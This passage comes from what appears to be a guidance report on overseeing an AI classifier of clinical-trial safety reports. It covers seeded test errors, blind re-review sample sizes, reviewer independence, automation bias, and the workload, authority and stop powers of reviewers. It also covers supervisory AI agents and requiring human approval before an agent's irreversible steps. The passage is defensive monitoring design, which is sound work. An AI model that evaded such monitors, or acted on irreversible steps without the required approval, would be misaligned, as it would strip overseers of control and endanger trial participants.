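Removing seeds safely matters most. At the European airport, a screener who found a planted item had to examine the bag again without it, so the test did not replace the real search. Creating a seed by changing the label on a live safety report would be much riskier, because a physician who missed it would send a real serious event to the routine pile. The sponsor should use copies of closed reports rather than live ones. Even copies could cause harm if a planted "participant" entered the safety database, or if a physician's correct answer triggered an urgent notice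 to a regulator. The software has to intercept the report as soon as the physician signs it or tries to contact the site, and someone in the quality unit should check every day that every seed has been removed. The quality unit also keeps the list of seeds, so that an inspector can tell them from records of real events.

Seeding does not suit every output. A dose error planted in a draft consent form could survive into the version that participants sign, so it should go in a training copy kept outside the document system. A hospital ranking often has no known right answer to test reviewers against.

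### Blind re-review of accepted outputs

A blind re-review uses a random sample of reports for which the first physician accepted the tool's label. A second physician classifies each report without seeing the label or the first decision. If the two physicians disagree, a third compares the report with the protocol's definition. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also recommends auditing a sample of agreements to detect rubber-stamping. Unlike seeding, this check uses the tool's real mistakes and adds nothing artificial to the safety system.

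The number of reports needed depends on the error rate that the sponsor wants to detect. If a share *r* of accepted outputs is wrong, the sample size for a 95% chance of including at least one error is

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *r*)

In the failing month, the 984 accepted reports include 14 errors (1.4%), so the required sample size *n* is roughly 210. This assumes that the second physician recognises every error she reads. If she catches only 80%, the sample must be about 260.

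A single error in the sample does not show that review has failed. Two errors pass even in the careful month, and a sample of 210 has more than a one in three chance of including at least one of them. A sample with no errors is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 1.4%. Working and failing review are much easier to tell apart over a quarter. In 630 re-read reports, the sponsor would expect about nine errors if review is failing and one or two if it is working.

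Re-reading 210 reports takes 17.5 hours a month, which is substantial for a department that spends 83 hours on first readings. The sponsor can reduce this time by sampling where errors do the most harm. If all 14 missed errors were serious events among the roughly 800 reports left as "not serious", re-reading about 170 of those reports would be enough. The sponsor could also draw extra reports from hospitals that are new to the trial, provided it analyses them separately.

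Blind re-review can miss the same errors as the first review because the second physician reads the same text. If the site never mentioned the hospital admission, both physicians will call the event "not serious". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues more broadly that people cannot reliably catch some of AI agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone.

### Were the overrides right?

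A physician who did not make the decision checks each override against the protocol and the facts available at the time. In the careful month, 18 of 28 overrides (64%) are right. In both the failing month and the month with the better tool, six of 16 are right, so this check cannot distinguish those two months either.

Combining the number of correct label changes with re-review gives an estimate of *d*, the share of errors that reviewers catch. Suppose the second physician finds three errors in a sample of 210 accepted reports, which suggests about 14 errors among all 984. The first physicians correctly changed six labels, so they caught roughly six of 20 errors, and the estimate for *d* is 30%. Because the sample contained only three errors, *d* could be anywhere from about 13% to 67%. Even the upper end is well below 90%, so the sponsor can tell that review is failing without planting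 errors.

The review should also check wrong overrides. In each of the three months, physicians change about ten correct labels, which the formula for residual error leaves out. Changes from "serious" to "not serious" are the dangerous ones, because the human review then hides a real serious event.

### Time, reasons and unapproved uses

Comparing review time with report length is more useful than averaging review times, because a few difficult reports can raise the average and hide many hurried reviews. If a physician spends no longer on a four-page narrative than on a half-page one, she is probably not reading to the end. A short review can still be reasonable for a report of a death, where one line decides the matter, so the sponsor should re-read a sample of the fastest approvals before drawing conclusions.

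Seeds can also show when attention fails. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss aviation security research centre, cites an airport study with planted images in which detection fell after ten minutes when the workload was high. A sponsor could compare catch rates early and late in a session, or on days with short and long queues, but with only 50 seeds a quarter it would need to pool a year or more of results.

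The person auditing the oversight process reads perhaps 30 of the physicians' written reasons and looks in each for the fact that decided the case. A growing share of identical sentences is a warning sign, and a reason that contradicts the report is a worse one. Good prose is weak evidence of careful review, particularly if software helped to write it. The sponsor can test whether the reasons reflect careful review by checking whether physicians who give specific reasons also catch more seeded errors.

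Unapproved uses rarely show up in the tool's log, because it doesn't record what happens after somebody copies the output. The people running the review have to trace where the output goes next. They can check exported lists, meeting papers and queue settings, and ask staff what they would miss if the tool disappeared. *Evaluation and Monitoring* recommends treating AI use outside a study's approved ethics protocol like any other protocol deviation. A use that falls outside the sponsor's use case but breaks no protocol needs a lighter response, but somebody still has to stop or approve it.

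### Changes, complaints and outcomes

A change in the tool should appear in the version number, but a change in the data may not appear anywhere, so the review team has to compare groups. If a fifth of all reports are serious, a hospital with 20 reports has only about a 1% chance of receiving no "serious" labels. That comparison would have exposed the packaging site in Bhandari's example. However, across 40 such hospitals, there is more than a one in three chance of at least one such result by luck, so the result is a reason to read that hospital's reports but does not prove a fault.

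An overall score can hide problems that matter to users. *AI Monitoring*, from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, a US non-profit, describes a model that predicted which heart failure patients would return to hospital. The model passed the usual statistical test of how well it ranked patients by risk, but the oversight committee then asked how often its high-risk flags were correct and learned that most were wrong. Staff soon learn to ignore such flags. For the safety classifier, the team should check separately how often "serious" and "not serious" labels are correct.

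Open complaints show whether anyone acts on disagreements. For health care, *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) recommends clear escalation routes and reporting of near misses, which are errors caught before they cause harm. Near misses are more frequent than injuries and reveal the same weaknesses. A department that reports none for six months is probably still making mistakes but no longer reporting them.

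Each oversight review should start with the unfinished actions from the last one, because a review's own findings can also go unresolved. GAO found that the TSA produced recommendations from its covert tests every six months but didn't require airports to act on them or track whether they did. The TSA later began to monitor improvement plans for each airport, but according to HSToday, a subsequent GAO review found that a new process for fixing weaknesses revealed by the tests had not fully worked.

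Later outcomes come closest to measuring whether oversight is effective, which Gaube and colleagues define as making harm less likely and less severe. For safety reports, the sponsor can compare accepted "not serious" labels with follow-up reports, hospital records that monitors have checked, and hospital stays recorded elsewhere in the trial data. This can reveal a hospital admission that the original report omitted and that both readers would therefore have missed. The sponsor then needs to improve the site's reporting, not the classifier. The check is slow, and IHI warns that linking AI outputs to outcomes takes considerable time and expertise. It also finds only events that someone recorded.

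### Who should run the review

The TSA's experience strongly supports independent testing. Its airports ran their own covert tests, and in 2015 the agency hired a contractor to run the same type of test at 40 of them. Results differed at most of the 40, and screeners did worse when the contractor tested them. Officials already suspected that some local tests had not stayed secret, because screeners at some airports detected far more than screeners at others on the same tests. Officials at seven of the ten airports that GAO contacted said they had difficulty finding anonymous testers. The gap between local and contractor results narrowed after headquarters discussed the findings with the airports.

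People who know the staff and work under the same manager can make a test easier without intending to, so the people in that account may not have cheated. The sponsor's head of drug safety approved the tool and manages the physicians, so he has two reasons to want a good result. Joyce and colleagues advise health systems to keep the team that oversees a tool separate from the team that deploys it, with no shared members if possible.

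The quality unit is a natural choice to lead the review. It can select the samples, hold the list of seeds and write the report, but its staff may not be able to judge whether an event was serious, so a physician from another programme can re-read the samples. A statistician can calculate the intervals, and someone who understands the software should be available to explain version changes. The head of drug safety should see the results and respond to them, but not be able to alter them. Under ICO's checklist, results should also reach senior management.

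If a CRO processes the reports, its own figures have the same weakness as the airports' local tests. The sponsor should draw at least part of the sample itself, and the contract has to give the sponsor access to the reports, labels and decision times. If a small company has nobody independent enough, it could exchange re-readers with a partner or hire one for a few days each quarter.

### How often, and what should trigger one early

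IHI suggests that health systems, at a minimum, review a tool at a fixed interval, with named metrics and thresholds that trigger a formal decision about whether to keep it. It does not prescribe the interval, but a sponsor can work one out from the damage that a late discovery would do. In the example, failing human review lets 14 errors through each month. Up to 42 errors could accumulate before a quarterly oversight review found them, and re-reading the quarter's 3,000 reports would take about 250 hours. With an annual review, those figures rise to 168 errors and about 1,000 hours.

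For the safety classifier, a workable schedule is:

| Interval | Checks |
|---|---|
| Monthly | Override count, review times, software version, open complaints, and whether all the seeds went in and came out |
| Quarterly | Seeded errors, blind re-review, correctness of overrides, written reasons, unapproved uses, changes in the data |
| Yearly | Later outcomes, a year of pooled seeding results, and whether the schedule itself still fits |

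The review schedule depends on volume. A team that uses a ranking tool for three trials a year should review it after each selection, and again when recruitment results arrive. A tool that polishes training slides may need only a short yearly check that nobody uses it for anything else.

Some events should bring the full review forward:

- The vendor changes the model, or the sponsor adds a population, language or report form.
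- The monthly override count moves well outside its usual range in either direction.
- Physicians miss three seeded errors in a row. For any given three, the chance is one in 1,000 if they catch 90% and about one in three if they catch 30%.
- A serious event comes to light that was visible in a report both the tool and the physician passed.
- The number of reports per physician rises sharply, or an experienced physician leaves.
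- Somebody suspends the tool, or the same complaint arrives for a third time.

The sponsor should decide in advance what happens while an early review is under way. The ICO's checklist suggests a fallback, such as moving to a partly or fully manual process. For safety reports, physicians could classify each report without seeing the label until the team knows whether the tool or the review is at fault. If the physicians themselves have been missing events, removing the label will not be enough, so a second physician should also read every report that the first classifies as "not serious".

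## Working conditions that keep review effective

If an oversight review finds that the safety physicians catch 30% of wrong labels instead of 90%, retraining them may not help. They may know how to classify a report but have only two minutes to do it, or their manager may want an explanation each time they delay one.

In a 2026 commentary on hospital care in *npj Digital Medicine*, van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen name four conditions that human judgement needs to protect patients. As Duke Health's *Comment* summarises them, the reviewer needs knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge its recommendations and the practical ability to intervene. The commentary offers a framework and does not measure how much each condition contributes.

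In *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues (2026) use these conditions to assess one person's job, comparing a specific checking duty with the information, time and authority of the person who has it. They propose that a serious shortage of any one of these can make the review fail, and that better explanations from the tool do not make up for missing time or authority. Their evidence is thin, since they analysed 64 public Reddit threads and the themes on AI documentation rest mainly on four of them. They present the results as propositions for others to test.

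### Knowledge of the system

One interviewee in *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* distinguished between "how to use a device" and "how to supervise a system". A physician can use the safety classifier just by opening the label, but to supervise it she has to know which trials the sponsor tested it on and which phrases it has misread. A sponsor could put this information on one page, with real examples of missed events, and update it after every oversight review. That would take a few hours a quarter. Physicians might look for the listed faults and overlook new ones, so the sponsor should also test them on kinds of wrong labels that the page does not mention.

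Vendors often offer tools that explain each output or display a confidence level, but this can backfire. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites research in which explanations made people more willing to accept recommendations, including incorrect ones.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed how large the problem can be. Their 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions and misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the questions. On those questions, people who saw its suggestion with an explanation picked the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 49% for people who had no AI. Also showing participants the AI's confidence whenever it was unsure made no significant difference.

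Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people rarely study each explanation and instead form a general impression of the AI's competence. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) treats checking as a trade-off between effort and benefit. On this view, people skip checks that take too much effort. This fits five studies with 731 participants, summarised in *AI Watchdog*, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking took less effort than doing the task alone.

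How much an explanation helps a physician review a safety report depends on the label. If the tool labels a report "serious", it can highlight the sentence about the hospital admission, and the physician can confirm it in seconds. A "not serious" label depends on the report containing no such sentence, so the tool has nothing to highlight and the physician must read the whole report to confirm the label. Explanations therefore help least with "not serious" labels, where errors do the most harm. A sponsor could reasonably show highlights with "serious" labels and no explanation with the others.

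### Time to assess outputs

Reviewers need enough time, and how they use it also matters. In the classifier use case, Dr Lind reads the report and records her own view before she opens the label. Buçinca and colleagues tested this order as one of three "cognitive forcing" designs, which interrupt people before they can accept an answer automatically. In the other two, participants had to press a button to see the AI's suggestion or wait 30 seconds for it.

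When the AI was wrong, people in the forcing designs picked the right ingredient 27% of the time, much better than 8% but far below the 49% for people working alone. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that judging first works better than waiting. Kunar's mammogram experiments are better evidence that the order itself matters.

Forcing also makes people less accurate when the AI is right. Over all the questions, people picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% with explanations alone. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, these averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy on the rest from about 72% to about 67%, which roughly cancelled out its benefit when the AI was wrong. The safety classifier is right about 200 times for each "not serious" label it gets wrong, so a sponsor should expect physicians who judge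 first to change more correct labels than they catch additional errors. Having them judge first is still worthwhile for safety reports, though less clearly for a hospital ranking.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The designs were especially ineffective for people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues had earlier found a similar difference, and their participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. Since judging first also saves no reading time, a department should expect workarounds. For example, a physician in a hurry can enter "unclear" as her own view and immediately open the label. The sponsor can watch for this by counting how often each physician's first view is "unclear".

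Some sponsors may prefer a prompt that makes the reviewer give a reason. The idea comes from medicine and aviation. In medicine, for example, a doctor might have to consider another diagnosis before accepting the first. The work of Buçinca and colleagues supports the idea only indirectly, because none of their designs asked for a written reason. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) nonetheless seems to credit them with showing that people rely on AI less when they must consider why it might be wrong. The paper also warns that too much friction can add to mental load and reduce performance.

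The wording of the prompt probably matters. A physician can answer "Why do you agree?" with a stock phrase, but to answer "Which line comes closest to meeting a seriousness criterion?" they have to go back to the report and look for evidence against the label. At 30 seconds per label, answering the second question for all 804 "not serious" labels would take almost seven hours a month, so the sponsor might ask it only about reports that already need a written reason.

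Oversight measures fail if reviewers have too much to check. *From Human Oversight to Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), a preprint that reviews governance frameworks, finds that they give little formal attention to cognitive load. It also reports a World Health Organization (WHO) warning that adding AI to overburdened clinics without adjusting workloads will not produce meaningful oversight. The Reddit accounts that Atiku and colleagues analysed suggest this could happen when an organisation raises workloads because it expects the tool to save time, but staff still have to do all the checking. Atiku and colleagues recommend measuring the remaining work and protecting time for it before counting any savings.

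A cap on workload does this directly. It should limit reading time or pages rather than the number of narratives, because ten four-page narratives take far longer to read than ten half-page ones. A sponsor might limit each physician to three and a half hours of reading a day and name a colleague to take any overflow the same day. Without that colleague, the cap would create a backlog and delay the review of serious events. This arrangement requires spare capacity that the department doesn't need on most days. *From model failure to system harm* recommends deciding before deployment what to do when demand exceeds capacity, such as adding staff, narrowing the tool's use or withdrawing it.

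Rotation can mean changing tasks during the day or changing people between trials. The airport study in which detection fell during busy sessions supports short sessions, though a sponsor should use its own seeded errors to find the right length. Moving physicians between trials brings in someone who may question a phrase that the regular reader has stopped noticing, but it also loses useful knowledge, such as the fact that one hospital writes "observed overnight" about patients who never left the emergency department. If four physicians share the work, moving one each quarter would keep most of that knowledge but require some time for handovers.

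### Authority to challenge outputs

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a doctor who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag could lead to unnecessary care. To override it, the doctor has to document and justify the decision and reassure the patient. If the doctor overrides the flag and the tool is right, the patient suffers from the delay and the doctor may be liable for it.

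Dr Lind faces a milder version of this. If she changes a label to "serious", colleagues have to start urgent work and will notice if she was mistaken, but if she wrongly accepts "not serious", it may be months before anyone notices. Even with full formal authority to override, she may find it easier to accept the label.

Atiku and colleagues recommend that human overseers have authority over individual outputs and over the system. The use case already gives Dr Lind both. She doesn't need to make every final decision. In several of the accounts Atiku and colleagues collected, oversight worked because the overseer could reach someone who could make the final decision.

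Whether she uses her authority will depend on what happened to the last physician who did. A sponsor can protect people who stop a process with a few written rules:

- The sponsor judges a suspension by what the physician knew that day, even if the tool turns out to have been working.
- Processing targets fall automatically for the days when the tool is off.
- The head of drug safety replies in writing within two working days, and gives a reason if he turns the tool back on.
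- A contract with a CRO pays for the time lost. If the sponsor pays only for each report processed, a physician who stops the tool costs her employer money.

Protecting physicians who suspend a tool will lead to some unnecessary suspensions. The protection cannot be unconditional, because someone might suspend a tool for convenience. The quality unit should review every suspension. It should also ask questions if a year passes without one, because the tool may have worked well or the physicians may have been afraid to suspend it.

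### Practical ability to intervene

An override can come too late to prevent a delay. If the software moves a report to the routine pile as soon as the label appears, the physician can correct the record only after the delay has begun. The label should therefore have no effect until she signs.

This is harder with AI agents that carry out several steps. *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* suggests that people overseeing an agent may need to know what it has already done, what it intends to do next and under what conditions it will stop or ask for help. Suppose an agent reads a report, emails the hospital a question and then updates the safety database. Someone who stops it after the email can still prevent the update, but the hospital will already have the question. The sponsor should list the irreversible steps and require a person's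 approval before each one.

Stopping a tool is realistic only if the work can continue without it. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* lists the ability to proceed safely when the system is unavailable as a requirement for meaningful oversight. Regular practice without the tool shows whether the department can work safely without it. Such practice may also help preserve skill, although the colonoscopy studies differ on how much skill people lose. *From model failure to system harm* recommends testing how staff respond when the system withholds some recommendations, which a sponsor could do on the same days as this practice.

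Safety physicians who judge before they see the AI's label regularly practise working unaided, but people who use other tools don't get this practice. A protocol author could draft one section without the tool each quarter, and a trial team could list its own first ten choices of hospital before opening the tool's ranking. Both are slower than using the tool, so a busy team will put them off unless it schedules them.

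### Whether every output needs a person

According to Toro-Tobon, the FDA, the European Union and the WHO all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them. The best non-legal argument for this is that a person reading the source can notice a kind of error that nobody anticipated. Patients may expect it too. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* cites an international survey in which 92.3% of patients considered oversight by the endoscopist necessary, although a doctor performing a procedure is in a different situation from a physician with 1,000 reports to review.

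The experts at the Duke Clinical Research Institute meeting, who thought such review infeasible at scale, also complained that failing to separate low-risk tools from high-risk ones leads to excessive validation and long delays. Others doubt that individual reviewers are the right safeguard. In The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), the legal scholar W. Nicholson Price II argues that oversight of medical AI relies too heavily on clinicians to check each recommendation. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) points out that, on complex medical reasoning tasks, AI systems alone can outperform people who use the same systems, though it accepts that such tasks do not reflect all of clinical practice.

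Part of this dispute is about volume. Nobody can read the six million data points of a large trial, but reviewing the hypothetical sponsor's 1,000 safety reports is feasible, at 83 hours a month. The sponsor can still ask whether those hours are well spent. The institute's experts proposed three ways to reduce review, and each leaves a different gap.

| Method | What it catches | What it misses |
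|---|---|---|
| A person reads every output | Errors visible in the source, including unforeseen kinds | Errors that a tired or hurried reader passes, and patterns across many reports |
| Escalation by risk | Errors in categories that the sponsor already considers dangerous | Dangerous cases in a category rated low-risk |
| Triage by uncertainty | Cases in which the model's confidence is low | Confident errors |
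| A supervisory AI agent | Slips by the first model, and gradual changes across many outputs | Faults that both models share, and its own breakdowns |

Escalation by risk fails badly if the risk rating comes from the tool itself. If only the reports that the tool labels "serious" go to a physician, nobody reviews the serious events it misses. The rating has to use facts that do not depend on the tool's label, such as the investigator's judgement or a known risk of liver damage.

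Triage by uncertainty would have let report 0412 through at a threshold of 90%, because the tool's confidence in "not serious" was 91%. Even if the confidence figures are accurate, about three of every 650 labels at 99.5% confidence will be wrong. The figures may also be inaccurate. If the model has learned that "sent home" rules out an admission, it will report high confidence each time it makes that mistake. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* describes a prostate cancer tool for which the platform sends uncertain scans to manual review, and users also escalate any case where the output does not seem to fit the scan. User escalation can catch errors made with high confidence, but only if somebody looks at the scan.

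A supervisory agent is a second AI system that checks the first. Experts at the Duke Clinical Research Institute propose that such agents assess output quality, monitor for drift and alert a person when a measure crosses a set threshold. An agent that compared results by site could have detected the missing high-risk ratings at Bhandari's packaging site.

For single errors, the benefit depends on how different the two models are. Let *c* be the share of the first model's errors that the second is bound to repeat, and *s* the share of the remaining errors that it catches. The share that passes both is

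*c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *s*)

If *s* is 80% and the models share no faults, 20% of errors get through, or 0.8 of the classifier's four missed events a month. If they share half their faults (*c* is 50%), 60% get through, or 2.4 events. Models built on the same language model probably share more faults than unrelated ones. A sponsor can estimate *c* by running the second model on known errors of the first. The sponsor also needs an alarm that goes off if the agent stops working, because an absence of alerts could mean either that the agent has found nothing wrong or that it has crashed.

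### Dividing up the 1,000 safety reports

For the hypothetical sponsor, the tool labels 196 reports a month "serious" and 804 "not serious", and four of the 804 are wrong. Suppose that investigators agree with 180 of the "serious" labels. Suppose also that 100 of the "not serious" reports are new versions of earlier reports in which only an administrative detail, such as a postcode, has changed. The sponsor could divide the work like this:

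| Reports | Number | Review | Hours a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Not serious", apart from administrative updates | 704 | Full independent read, label hidden | 58.7 |
| "Serious", but the investigator disagrees | 16 | Full independent read, label hidden | 1.3 |
| "Serious", and the investigator agrees, random selection | 30 | Full independent read, label hidden | 2.5 |
| "Serious", and the investigator agrees, all others | 150 | Two-minute check of the highlighted line | 5.0 |
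| Administrative updates | 100 | Random sample of 10 read in full | 0.8 |

The total is about 68 hours, a saving of 15. The sponsor can save this much without reading less of what matters.

The 150 short checks are safe because those reports go on to urgent assessment anyway. The 30 random reports keep the label hidden from physicians, who could infer it if the queue for full reading contained only reports labelled "not serious". Adding these 30 reports and the 16 disagreements raises the share of serious reports in the queue from one in 176 to about one in 15, which should also make physicians less likely to overlook them. Most of the added cases will be clear-cut, so they may help physicians less with doubtful ones.

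Only the administrative updates go largely unread. A physician has already read the original reports, and an ordinary program, not the AI tool, compares each update with the original field by field. Corrected dates do not count as administrative, because moving a discharge from Sunday to Monday can turn a clinic visit into an overnight stay.

In a running trial, the time saved by shortening review further would not justify the serious events missed. Suppose the sponsor gave only a two-minute check to 500 of the monthly "not serious" reports where the tool is confident and the investigator agrees. This would save another 25 hours a month. If one of the tool's four monthly errors is among those reports, and a full read catches 80% of such errors while a short check catches 30%, the sponsor would miss about six more serious events a year and save 300 hours, or 50 hours for each missed event.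 The judgment might be different for a medicine with a long safety record.

The tool saves little time, so switching it off adds little work. Reading everything in full on a practice day takes about 45 minutes more across the department. Suspending the tool for five days for a trial that supplies a fifth of the reports adds the same 45 minutes in total.

Under version 1 of the use case, nobody may use the label to decide how carefully to read a report, so this division needs a new version and a new risk rating. The head of drug safety signs it because he owns the decision to use the tool. His signature should cover the assumptions as well as the table: five minutes for a full read, a catch rate of 80% and 68 hours of physicians' time. The manager who controls staffing signs for the hours. The quality unit draws the random samples and reports what they contain, but does not sign the division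 because it will later judge whether the division worked. Dr Lind signs only for the reports she has read or checked. For the 90 updates that nobody opens, the record gives the rule and the name of the head of drug safety.
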